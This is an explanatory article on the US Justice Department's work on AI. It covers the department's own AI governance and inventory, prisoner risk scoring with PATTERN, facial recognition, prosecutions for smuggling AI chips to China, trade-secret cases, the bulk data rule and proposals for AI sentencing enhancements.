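# The US Department of Justice and AI: enforcement, export controls and policy

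## What is the Justice Department's role in AI, and how does it govern its own use?

The United States Department of Justice (DOJ) is the federal government's law office and its main law enforcement department. The Attorney General, a member of the President's cabinet, heads it. Its lawyers prosecute federal crimes and represent the government in civil suits, and it includes police agencies and the federal prison system. Congress has never given the DOJ an AI statute to administer, so it applies older laws to new conduct involving AI. It also uses AI itself in investigations, prisons and litigation. Since autumn 2026 the Trump administration has called AI "Super Intelligence", or SI. The department treats the two terms as synonyms on its *Super Intelligence* web page.

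A few offices handle most AI cases. The National Security Division covers espionage, export control and foreign influence, and the Criminal Division covers fraud and computer crime. The Antitrust Division enforces competition law, and the Civil Rights Division enforces the laws against discrimination in areas such as housing and lending. The Civil Division defends the government in court and sues on its behalf. The 93 US Attorneys bring most federal prosecutions in their own districts, and the FBI investigates for all of these offices.

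A prosecutor's power differs from a regulator's mainly in its timing. A regulator writes rules in advance, grants licences and inspects, while a prosecutor acts after the event, under a statute that already existed when the defendant acted, and must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. In civil suits, DOJ usually needs to show only that its case is more likely true than not. DOJ writes few rules and has no general power to make a developer test a model before release. It chooses which cases to bring, what sentences to seek and how much credit to give a company for its internal controls, and it publishes some of those choices so that companies will adjust. On December 3, for example, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors who assess compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. Such guidance does not bind courts, and a later Attorney General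 can withdraw it.

### The 2020 strategy and the bodies of 2024

In December 2020 the Department of Justice (2020) published its first AI strategy, a plan for its own use of AI from the office of its Chief Information Officer, with the workforce as its first goal. In November 2024 DOJ's inspector general, its internal watchdog, criticised the department for having no updated public strategy, according to FedScoop's *Justice Department OIG calls out lack of an updated public AI strategy*.

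By then Lisa Monaco, Deputy Attorney General under President Biden and the department's second-ranking official, had introduced several AI measures alongside the old document. She announced many of them in a February 2024 speech at Oxford, which DOJ archives as *Deputy Attorney General Lisa O. Monaco Delivers Remarks*. The department's *Shaping the Department's Artificial Intelligence Efforts* describes her Justice AI initiative as a series of meetings with people from civil society, industry, academia, law enforcement and national security. Monaco also told prosecutors to seek longer sentences where AI made a crime more dangerous, and she made AI the top priority of the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, a joint DOJ and Commerce Department group that pursues illegal transfers of technology.

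The same month, Attorney General Merrick Garland named Jonathan Mayer the department's first Chief Science and Technology Advisor and Chief AI Officer, according to the Department of Justice's *Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Designates Jonathan Mayer*. Mayer taught computer science and public affairs at Princeton and had worked as a technologist at the Federal Communications Commission. FedScoop reported that he would also lead the Emerging Technology Board, which coordinates decisions on AI across the department. Under the compliance plan the department wrote for the White House, the Chief AI Officer reported to the Deputy Attorney General, who had set up the board.

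Much of this activity responded to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The order required every large agency to name a Chief AI Officer, list its uses of AI each year, and follow risk rules from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies. It also required the Attorney General to coordinate civil rights enforcement involving AI and to report to the President within a year on AI in criminal justice. DOJ appointed the officer, set up the board, produced the compliance plan and expanded its inventory. It completed the criminal justice report in December 2024, a little past the deadline. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

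### What outlasted the order

Several requirements survived the revocation of Biden's order. The annual inventory did not depend on the order, because Congress had already required it in the Advancing American AI Act, part of the defence authorisation law for fiscal year 2023. In April 2025, Trump's OMB issued its own memorandum, M-25-21, which kept the requirement for a Chief AI Officer and for a governance board at each large agency.

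The position of Chief AI Officer therefore survives, but it is harder to establish who holds it. *U.S. Justice Department Appoints Chief Science and AI Advisor* (Werner, 2024), a consultancy's blog post updated in February 2026, cites a trade press report that the position might be vacant after Mayer. Yet the Department of Justice's *Chief Data Officer Annual Report* (2026) describes officials working closely with the Chief AI Officer during 2025, without naming that person. The two accounts could both be true if an acting official filled the role. The department then advertised the job, again combined with that of science adviser, with applications closing on June 10, 2026. The new officer will ordinarily report to the Assistant Attorney General for Legal Policy, a step below the Deputy Attorney General, to whom Mayer's position reported on AI.

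The Emerging Technology Board helped review the 2024 inventory, but DOJ does not mention it in the April 2026 report or the job advertisement. M-25-21 requires the department to have a board of this kind, but it is unclear whether the Emerging Technology Board fills that role under the same name. Justice AI was a programme of meetings and left no standing body.

The inspector general's complaint about the strategy still held in April 2026, when DOJ listed an interim AI policy, a new AI strategy and compliance plan, a governance rubric and a staff literacy campaign as work still to complete. OMB's memorandum had given agencies 180 days from April 2025 to publish their strategies.

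### The DOJ Super Intelligence Task Force

The administration's own addition, the DOJ Super Intelligence Task Force, deals with AI use outside the department. DOJ launched it on November 5, 2026, under Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward and Associate Deputy Attorney General Stephen Weiss. According to J News Network's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), which closely follows DOJ's release, it targets foreign states and the groups they sponsor, transnational criminal organisations, and individuals or companies that use AI for fraud or other unlawful conduct. Weiss said it also aims to ensure that companies keep "vigorous internal controls" so that their AI behaves as intended. Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, described the task force's job as coordinating criminal and civil enforcement and acting as DOJ's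 main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force.

The White House task force is a separate body chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It adopted its charter on October 15, 2026, as Gold reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026). The charter started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. According to The Next Web's *Trump's AI task force starts work* (2026), members discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting. They agreed to commission a report on AI risk, and one vice chair, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system for AI companies to report breaches, hacks and similar problems. The companies' commitments rest on an accord that Trump has called "morally binding". Attorney General Todd Blanche presented the DOJ group as the department's means of working with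 Clayton. DOJ can add subpoenas and charges, but only where conduct breaks an existing law.

DOJ has another AI task force, the AI Litigation Task Force, to challenge state AI laws in court. The Attorney General created it in the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) memorandum of January 9. Neither group has an announced role in supervising DOJ's own AI. The Chief AI Officer still has that job, which has grown.

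### What DOJ uses AI for

DOJ's latest inventory, for 2025, lists 315 uses of AI, up 31% from 241 in 2024. The 2023 count is uncertain. The Department of Justice's *AI Inventory* page reports a 1,507% rise from 2023 to 2024, which implies 15 uses in 2023, while FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows* gives four. Better reporting probably accounts for much of the 2024 increase, since officials deliberately widened that year's survey and all 42 DOJ components answered it.

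Of the 315 entries, 188 were in active use, according to MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025*, and about 62% of those were for law enforcement. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* gives a lower share, 54%, because it counts every entry, including pilots, which lean towards office work. The list is incomplete because DOJ withheld some information under legal and policy restrictions, as FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* notes.

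DOJ classed 114 entries as "high-impact", OMB's term for AI whose output significantly affects people's rights or safety. Some look clerical. The Civil Division went from one use to 17, seven of them high-impact, including tools to cut the backlog in immigration litigation and to detect fraud in compensation claims. The office that supports the US Attorneys has used generative AI from the data company Palantir since June 2025 to analyse case information. Other uses are closer to identifying suspicious behaviour. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives runs a model over airline travel data to pick out "atypical" routes. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union told FedScoop that an algorithm nobody understands could mark any traveller as suspicious. Jacob Hoffman-Andrews of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked whether defendants would have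 tools to search the evidence as well as prosecutors can.

The FBI has adopted AI faster than it has completed the required safeguards. Its uses rose from 19 to 50 in a year, and nine of its law enforcement uses are high-impact. All nine were already in operation when DOJ posted the inventory, but the FBI had not completed the required risk steps for any of them, FedScoop reported. Under M-25-21, those steps include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring and human oversight. OMB had given agencies until April 2026 to comply, so the FBI was not yet in breach, but agents were using the tools on real cases before anyone had documented the checks.

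### Facial recognition

Several of the FBI's high-impact tools identify people by their faces or other physical traits, and Biometric Update's *FBI's AI, biometrics boom is accelerating, but paperwork isn't keeping up* also criticizes thin documentation. Earlier, in September 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported that few of the FBI staff with access to one commercial face-search service had taken the training the bureau recommended. That December, DOJ adopted an interim department-wide facial recognition policy that barred unlawful use, told staff not to treat a match as sole proof of identity, and ruled out searches based solely on activity the First Amendment protects, such as attending a protest.

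The same principle appears in the 2025 inventory. The US Marshals Service, which hunts fugitives and transports prisoners, uses Clearview AI, a company that built its database from billions of images it collected online. DOJ describes a Clearview result as an investigative lead that officers must corroborate before they act. The rule is sound, but the inventory entry does not show how often officers follow it. The Marshals are also considering Amazon's Rekognition software for finding duplicate prisoner records, and DOJ left every risk management field blank for it. The blanks are less alarming than they would be for a live system because the tool was still in development or acquisition.

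### The December 2024 report

The 77-page report that Executive Order 14110 required is DOJ's fullest statement on the use of AI in identification and surveillance, forensic analysis, predictive policing and risk assessment. In each area, the report describes possible gains in speed, consistency or accuracy, and the same dangers: models that learn from skewed records, tools that perform worse for some groups than for others, and staff who defer too readily to a score. It recommends that agencies test a tool before deployment and keep testing it afterwards, disclose how they use it, train the people who rely on it, and leave consequential decisions to a person.

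These recommendations to police forces, courts and prisons had no force of law, and the order behind them was revoked within two months. The Council on Criminal Justice's *DOJ Report on AI in Criminal Justice* nonetheless calls the department's report "a valuable resource" because the technical and civil rights problems it describes do not depend on which administration's policy applies. DOJ's experience with prison risk scores supports that view.

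### PATTERN: scoring federal prisoners

The Bureau of Prisons, the part of DOJ that runs federal prisons, uses predictive tools from the day a prisoner arrives. BRAVO estimates the likelihood of misconduct, which helps set the prisoner's security level. PATTERN, the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs, estimates the risk of reoffending after release. Congress ordered DOJ to develop such a system in the First Step Act of 2018, which lets many federal prisoners earn earlier release by taking part in programmes. DOJ published PATTERN in July 2019.

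DOJ's 2025 inventory lists PATTERN as an "agentic" system (one that carries out tasks with some independence) in use since July 2025. But PATTERN is a table of points that a case manager could add up by hand, and the bureau had already been using it for years by then. The entry may refer to newer software built around the score.

The criminologists Grant Duwe and Zachary Hamilton derived the points from records of people released from federal prison in earlier years. They counted any new arrest or return to federal custody within three years as reoffending. Each sex has its own scale for any reoffending and another for violent reoffending. Some items are fixed or nearly so: age, criminal history, past violence or escapes, and whether the present offence was violent or sexual. Others can change in prison, including disciplinary reports, education, drug treatment, work and completed programmes.

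Fixed items such as age and criminal history affect the score much more than completing programmes does. On the men's general scale in version 1.3 of the tool, being under 26 adds 35 points and having the longest criminal history adds 40, while completing more than ten programmes subtracts 12. A young man with a long record therefore starts at 75 on two items, and no amount of coursework brings him near the score of a 60-year-old first offender. This weighting is statistically defensible because age and criminal record are among the best predictors of arrest, but it fits less well with a law meant to reward effort.

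The total places each prisoner at minimum, low, medium or high risk, which affects how many programme credits they earn and whether they can use them. Every eligible prisoner earns 10 days of credit for each 30 days of approved activity. Those at minimum or low risk earn 15 once they have held that level over two assessments. Credits can move a prisoner sooner to a halfway house or home confinement, and can bring supervised release forward by up to a year. Medium- and high-risk prisoners generally cannot use their credits unless they lower their score or persuade the warden to make an exception. In March 2020 Attorney General William Barr also made the score a factor in choosing whom to send home during the Covid-19 pandemic.

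The First Step Act requires DOJ to review PATTERN every year, and the department's research arm, the National Institute of Justice, commissions the studies. The early reviews were favourable on accuracy. The usual measure is the "area under the curve", the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. PATTERN's scales scored in the high 0.7s, which is respectable for a tool of this kind but means they rank roughly one such pair in five in the wrong order.

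The reviewers also found mistakes in how the bureau had computed scores. NPR reported in January 2022 that about 14,000 people had been placed in the wrong risk category. In the December 2021 review, the general scales overpredicted reoffending by Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners relative to white prisoners, while some violence scales underpredicted it. The studies may understate the overprediction for Black prisoners because they count arrests. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the gap between predicted and actual offending is wider than the studies measure.

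In January 2020, after public criticism, DOJ dropped two items from the tool: age at first conviction and whether the person had surrendered voluntarily to begin the sentence. It later corrected the scoring in version 1.3, and in 2022 it moved the cut-offs between risk levels. Officials estimated that 36% more Black men and 26% more Hispanic men might then qualify as minimum or low risk, NPR reported that April. For those prisoners, the change meant months at home. However, the new cut-offs did not change how the tool ranked prisoners, so they could not correct any scores that run too high for one group.

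Hoffman-Andrews raised a more basic objection, telling FedScoop that any AI which predicts whether someone will commit a crime is "fundamentally problematic". But the First Step Act ties release to risk, and without a published score, prison staff would judge risk themselves, by standards nobody could revalidate. PATTERN's flaws became known because Congress had required DOJ to keep checking the tool and publish the results. The inventory offers less than that for most of its other 314 entries.

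### Grants for predictive policing

DOJ also pays for AI that it does not run. Its grants have helped local police buy or test predictive policing software, which forecasts where crime will occur or who will be involved. The evidence for it is mixed at best. In Shreveport, Louisiana, a DOJ-funded experiment that RAND researchers published in 2014 found no significant fall in property crime. A 2015 trial in Los Angeles, by a team that included founders of the company selling the software, found a modest reduction in crime, but the city's police dropped the product in 2020. Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Yvette Clarke began asking DOJ about the grants in 2021 and learned that it kept no specific record of how much of its largest police grant programme went to such tools. In January 2024 they and several other senators urged Garland to halt the funding until DOJ could ensure that recipients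 would not use it to discriminate. They argued that the systems are trained on records of past policing and so send officers back to the neighbourhoods they already patrol most, where new arrests seem to confirm the forecast.

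## How does the department keep AI chips, secrets and data from foreign rivals?

Developers train and run large AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once. The American company Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced GPUs to China, partly to slow China's military use of AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department agency, writes these export rules, grants licences and investigates breaches. DOJ prosecutes people and companies that break the rules on purpose. It also prosecutes employees who take AI designs from American companies, and since 2025 it has enforced its own rule on foreign access to Americans' personal data.

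### How a chip export becomes a crime

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips need an export licence, and for which destinations and buyers. If an exporter ships a restricted chip to China without a licence, BIS can impose a civil fine regardless of what the exporter knew or intended. The same shipment is a crime under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 only if the exporter acted wilfully, which generally means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. Each criminal violation carries up to 20 years in prison.

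Wilfulness is the hard part to prove, because a reseller can say that it believed its customer. Prosecutors therefore look for lies, such as a fake end user or a false label, which suggest that the exporter knew where the goods were really going and that the destination mattered. Courts can also treat wilful blindness, meaning deliberately avoiding knowledge of a crime, as knowledge. The same lies often support further charges of smuggling (up to 10 years in prison), money laundering (up to 20) and false statements (up to five).

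### The Disruptive Technology Strike Force

DOJ and Commerce launched the Disruptive Technology Strike Force in February 2023 to bring together the agencies that handle such cases. Matthew Olsen of DOJ's National Security Division and Matthew Axelrod of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security led it. The FBI, Homeland Security Investigations and 14 US Attorneys' Offices in 12 metropolitan regions took part, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice and Commerce Departments Announce Creation of Disruptive Technology Strike Force*. By February 2024, the strike force had 15 local cells, was expanding to three more regions and had added the Pentagon's Defense Criminal Investigative Service, according to the Department of Justice's *Readout of Disruptive Technology Strike Force One-Year Summit*.

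The first cases did not involve AI chips. Olsen presented five of them in May 2023, in *Assistant Attorney General for National Security Matthew G. Olsen Delivers Remarks*. Two concerned alleged procurement networks for Russia's military and intelligence services, and two concerned engineers who allegedly stole source code to market it to Chinese competitors. In the fifth, prosecutors accused a Chinese national of trying to sell Iran materials for weapons of mass destruction.

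It is unclear whether the Strike Force still operates under that name. DOJ did not mention the Strike Force when announcing chip-smuggling cases in Tampa and Houston in late 2025, although the agencies that investigated the cases were all members. The department has moved some of the Strike Force's early pages to its web archive, but that may reflect only the change of administration.

### Hao Global, step by step

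The Houston case shows the smuggling method in most detail, partly because the main purchaser has pleaded guilty. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, founded Hao Global in 2014 and left it inactive until October 2024. He then began ordering Nvidia chips from a vacant office suite with a fake address, according to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. The Wire China, a business news magazine, used court documents to reconstruct what followed.

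The first customer was a company in Shenzhen. Hsu paid the computer maker Lenovo $10.8 million for 60 baseboards, which are circuit boards that each connect up to eight GPUs. He told Lenovo's compliance staff that the end user was American. In November 2024 a courier collected the boards in North Carolina, took them to New York, and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong.

The second customer was Fortune Global, a logistics company in Hong Kong. In mid-January 2025 it sent Hao Global $1.5 million, and within two days Hsu deposited the same amount with Lenovo. The full order was worth $55.6 million and covered 300 baseboards holding 2,400 chips, two thirds of them H200s and the rest H100s. This time Hsu named a Thai AI company as the end user. BIS agents detained the first shipment in Atlanta in February.

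Hsu then turned to warehouses around New York. Prosecutors allege that Fanyue Gong used a group chat to tell workers there to cover Nvidia's labels with those of a fake brand, SANDKYAN. The group allegedly declared the goods as "adapters" and exported them to Canada, probably for transshipment to China.

In May 2025 agents received information about pallets of GPUs in a New Jersey warehouse. They sent in an undercover officer and quietly removed the chips. The smugglers apparently believed thieves had taken them, and someone linked to Fortune Global offered the undercover officer $1 million to return the chips. Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing data centre company, allegedly organised a team to inspect them while investigators watched on camera. The group wired the money to an account the government controlled. When the group's trucks arrived the next day, BIS agents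 detained the goods.

Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export on October 10, 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. They exported or tried to export at least $160 million of chips, but that figure overstates what reached China. Hao Global paid its supplier only about $53 million, and agents intercepted some of the goods. More than $50 million in wire transfers came from China, some through banks elsewhere in Asia.

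Hsu faces up to 10 years in prison. Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty, and in June 2026 the judge delayed their trial. Prosecutors have not accused Lenovo, which told The Wire China that the customer had falsified its identity and paperwork.

### Tampa, Super Micro and Greg Lui

Three other cases follow a similar pattern but differ greatly in scale. In Tampa, the alleged front company was Janford Realtor, which never handled a property deal. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes four shipments through Malaysia and Thailand, two of which agents stopped.

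In a much larger case, prosecutors in March 2026 charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker: its co-founder Wally Liaw, the Taiwan manager Steven Chang and a contractor, Willy Sun. A Southeast Asian company allegedly bought about $2.5 billion of servers, of which at least $510 million worth went illegally to China. The group allegedly set out dummy servers in place of the ones it had shipped to satisfy inspectors. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that a recording shows Sun and others using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers before a Commerce Department inspection.

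Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on October 8, 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Super Micro, which had already dismissed him, is not a defendant in the case.

In the newest of the four cases, agents arrested Greg Lui, owner of Earthmade Computer near Los Angeles, on October 1, 2026. The Department of Justice announced a three-count indictment in *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). Lui allegedly labelled shipments as bound for Malaysia or Singapore, destinations that did not require a licence at the time, so the paperwork looked valid when the servers left the United States.

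| Case | Value | Hardware | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, Houston | At least $160 million exported or attempted | H100 and H200 chips | Hsu and company pleaded guilty; Gong and Yuan deny the charges |
| Janford Realtor, Tampa | $3.89 million in wire payments | 400 A100 chips exported; 50 H200 chips and ten H100 supercomputers stopped | Four people indicted in November 2025 |
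| Super Micro servers, New York | At least $510 million allegedly diverted | Servers with B200, H100 and H200 chips | Sun's sentencing due September 2027; Liaw pleaded not guilty, due in court May 2027; Chang at large |
| Earthmade Computer, Los Angeles | Over $300 million alleged | Servers with Nvidia GPUs | Lui arrested in October 2026 |

Commerce has since moved to close the route Lui allegedly used. On November 16, 2026, it announced that exporters would need licences to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. The licence requirement would let BIS question a suspicious buyer before the chips leave.

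### How much smuggling do the cases stop?

In a joint statement with Commerce, the Department of Justice (2026) counted 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, involving "billions of dollars' worth" of semiconductors. That dollar figure probably includes the full $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) gives a total of about $974 million for the four cases above, but this combines the value of goods with the Tampa wire payments.

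Independent estimates of the whole trade are much larger. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The Houston group ordered about 7,000, at roughly $23,000 each. At that price, $974 million would buy about 42,000 chips, and the four cases span more than two years. The research group Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips equal at least 25% of those that Chinese AI companies obtain legally, according to *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026), an NBC News report. These estimates are rough because smugglers hide their sales, but they suggest that prosecutors reach only a minority of the trade.

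BIS has limited means to find the rest. CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* cites Caleb Withers of the same think tank, who noted that a single shipment of high-end chips had cost more than the agency's annual enforcement budget. The Wire China reported that BIS has also lost many staff since the start of 2025. The policy analyst Lennart Heim told the magazine that stopping all smuggling would not be cost-effective. He doubted that schemes like Houston's could supply the largest AI developers, but thought they could serve research institutes or military users. Nvidia disputes the military risk, saying that China has enough domestic chips for military use.

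### Does legal trade weaken the prosecutions?

On December 8, 2025, the day DOJ announced the Houston case, President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200 chips to China. The US Attorney in Houston had just called the smuggled chips, many of them H200s, "the building blocks of AI superiority". Under the arrangement, chips made in Taiwan pass through the United States for a security review and a 25% tariff before Commerce licenses their export. In a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal said Commerce had approved some buyers with no physical presence at their listed addresses.

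The change does not excuse earlier smuggling. Elly Rostoum, a former National Security Council staff member, told CyberScoop that DOJ must still enforce the law as it stood when the defendants acted. A buyer who evades the licensing process also avoids the vetting meant to make legal sales safe.

Still, the policy has complicated the Houston case. In early June 2026 Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to give the defence non-public White House material on chip sales to China, and indicated that he would dismiss the case if they refused. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026) reported that DOJ claimed the material was privileged. Hoyt withdrew the demand on June 15 and delayed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). Prosecutors do not have to prove that the chips harmed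 national security, but a jury may find the offence less serious when the government licenses sales of the same model.

### What did Nvidia know?

Prosecutors have charged resellers and brokers, but not Nvidia. Pressure to look further up the supply chain grew in November 2026 over Megaspeed, a Singapore company. Megaspeed had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips since June 2024, according to a senators' letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The senators also cited press reports that a Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence operative. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had acknowledged a close relationship with that executive.

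Commerce opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after investigators asked for sales records. DOJ then took over the criminal inquiry. As of November 11, 2026, no charges had been reported against Megaspeed or Nvidia, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

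On November 17, fifteen national security and AI policy specialists asked Attorney General Todd Blanche to investigate Nvidia itself, in a letter organised by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. They wanted DOJ to establish whether Nvidia had kept selling to customers after receiving evidence of diversion, or had "deliberately blinded itself" to violations. Such wilful blindness could make the company criminally liable without proof that anyone there knew for certain where the chips were going.

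Nvidia did not answer NBC's request for comment on the letter. Its board announced a committee on national security and export controls the same day. The company had earlier told The Wire China that it sells mainly to well-known partners who help ensure compliance, and that it does not support or repair restricted products. On December 6, Blanche said on television that DOJ had no evidence that Nvidia was breaking criminal law and that the company was not a target (Faisal, 2026, *Blanche Says DOJ Has No Evidence Nvidia or Jensen Huang Broke Laws*). He added that new evidence could change that.

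### Linwei Ding and other trade-secret cases

Rivals can also gain by copying AI hardware designs. Prosecutors can charge people who steal them under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which has two main offences. Theft of trade secrets covers taking valuable confidential information for someone else's economic benefit, and carries up to 10 years in prison. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years, but prosecutors must also prove that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agent.

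Linwei Ding, a Chinese national whom Google hired in 2019, faced both charges. Prosecutors said that from May 2022 Ding copied confidential material into a notes application on a work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. The documents described Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems, and the software and network cards that join thousands of chips into a supercomputer. Meanwhile, Ding was starting an AI company in China called Zhisuan.

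DOJ first charged Ding with four counts of theft in March 2024 and later expanded the case to 14 counts. On January 29, 2026, a San Francisco jury took three hours to convict him on all 14, seven of theft and seven of espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

The espionage convictions are less secure than the verdict suggests. MLex's *Former google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reported that in June Judge Vince Chhabria refused Ding an acquittal or a new trial, but put off deciding whether the government had proved that he intended to benefit the Chinese state. Chhabria found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, which supports the theft counts. Ding had not been sentenced at that point.

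Earlier cases concerned self-driving cars. Anthony Levandowski left Google's car project in 2016 and founded a company that Uber bought. Prosecutors charged him with 33 counts in 2019. He pleaded guilty to one and was sentenced to 18 months in prison, but President Trump pardoned him in January 2021 before he had served any of it. Xiaolang Zhang, a former Apple engineer, pleaded guilty to stealing secrets from Apple's car project and was sentenced to 120 days in 2024. Weibao Wang, another former Apple engineer, left for China after agents searched his home in 2018. DOJ charged him in one of the Strike Force's first five cases.

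### The China Initiative

From November 2018 to February 2022, DOJ ran many of its trade-secret and research cases under a programme called the China Initiative. Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched it, arguing that China was stealing American technology on too large a scale for ordinary casework to handle. DOJ said about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions involved conduct that would benefit the Chinese state.

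Some cases fitted that purpose. A jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal aviation secrets, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. But many prosecutions of academics concerned undisclosed Chinese funding or positions rather than theft. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee in 2021, and prosecutors dropped charges against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2022. In December 2021, *MIT Technology Review* identified 77 cases with more than 150 defendants. Only about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then, and only 19 cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage.

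The programme also appears to have discouraged legitimate research. The sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities in 2021 and 2022. About 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 42% were afraid to conduct research. They also found that more scientists of Chinese descent had been leaving the United States since the programme began. The survey did not use a random sample, and the pandemic and better opportunities in China may explain some departures, so the size of the programme's effect is uncertain.

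Olsen ended the China Initiative on February 23, 2022. He said a review had found no evidence that prosecutors acted out of bias, but that grouping the cases under one country's name had created a harmful perception that DOJ held people with ties to China to a different standard. DOJ replaced the initiative with a strategy covering several hostile states, and the National Security Division became more involved in deciding whether to charge academics. Prosecutors continued to use the same statutes, as in Ding's case.

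### The bulk data rule

DOJ usually enforces rules that others write, but it wrote the rule on bulk sensitive data itself. President Biden ordered the rule in Executive Order 14117 of February 2024, and it took effect in April 2025 under Trump. The rule limits access to Americans' data by China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, and by companies and people with specified ties to them.

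The rule applies when a transaction involves human genomes from more than 100 people, fingerprints or other biometric identifiers from more than 1,000 people, precise locations of more than 1,000 devices, or health or financial records of more than 10,000 people. Removing names or encrypting the data does not exempt it. The rule also covers certain data about government personnel and sensitive sites in any amount.

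Above those thresholds, Americans may not sell or license the data to the listed countries or to people covered by the rule, or give them access to bulk genetic data. Employment, investment and supplier contracts that would give them access to the other kinds of data are legal only with prescribed security measures. An American who sells data to a buyer in any other foreign country must include a contract term that forbids resale to the listed countries. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison.

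AI was one reason for the order. A foreign intelligence service could use AI to combine location, health and financial records and pick out people to blackmail or recruit. It could also train better models on those records. The rule can also cover a finished model. In one of DOJ's examples, a company trains a chatbot on bulk health data and knowingly licenses it to its Chinese parent company. If the chatbot can reproduce the records, DOJ treats the licence as a prohibited data sale, even if the company never hands over the original files.

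## How does the department prosecute AI-enabled crime, and when is a company liable?

Outside national security, most crimes committed with AI are familiar offences, such as fraud and obscenity, though the use of AI may affect the sentence. Deciding whether a company is liable is harder, because an AI system can do something illegal that nobody at the company asked for.

### Should AI lengthen a sentence?

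In a February 2024 speech at Oxford, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco compared AI to a gun. American law punishes a robbery more severely when the robber carries a firearm, because the weapon makes the crime more dangerous. Monaco argued that AI can also make a crime more dangerous. She told prosecutors to seek longer sentences in such cases and said DOJ would seek changes to the sentencing rules if they proved inadequate.

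A sentencing enhancement increases the punishment when a particular fact was part of the crime. Congress writes some enhancements into statutes, such as the one that adds at least five years for using a gun in a violent federal crime. Most are in the federal sentencing guidelines, which the US Sentencing Commission writes. A judge starts from a base level for the offence, adds or subtracts levels for facts such as the amount stolen or a guilty plea, and finds the resulting sentencing range in a table. Judges must consider the range but can go above or below it.

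Under the 2025 guidelines, for example, wire fraud starts at level 7. A loss between $3.5 million and $9.5 million adds 18 levels, and "sophisticated means" adds two. At level 27, a defendant in the lowest criminal history category faces 70 to 87 months in prison, before any reductions. If using AI added two more levels, the range would be 87 to 108 months.

The same example shows why an AI enhancement may be unnecessary. If AI helps a fraudster steal more money, the larger loss already raises the sentence, and the increase for sophisticated means may account for the use of AI. Adding levels for AI could then punish the same harm twice. A gun is different because it endangers people even if the robber never fires it, and the amount stolen does not reflect that danger. The argument for an AI enhancement is strongest where the danger exceeds the measurable harm, as when someone uses AI to plan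 an attack that fails.

An AI enhancement could also be outdated quickly as AI becomes ordinary office software. A similar enhancement, in the guideline for possessing or distributing child sexual abuse material, adds two levels for using a computer. The Commission reported in 2021 that more than 95% of offenders received that increase, so it no longer distinguished the worst offenders from the rest.

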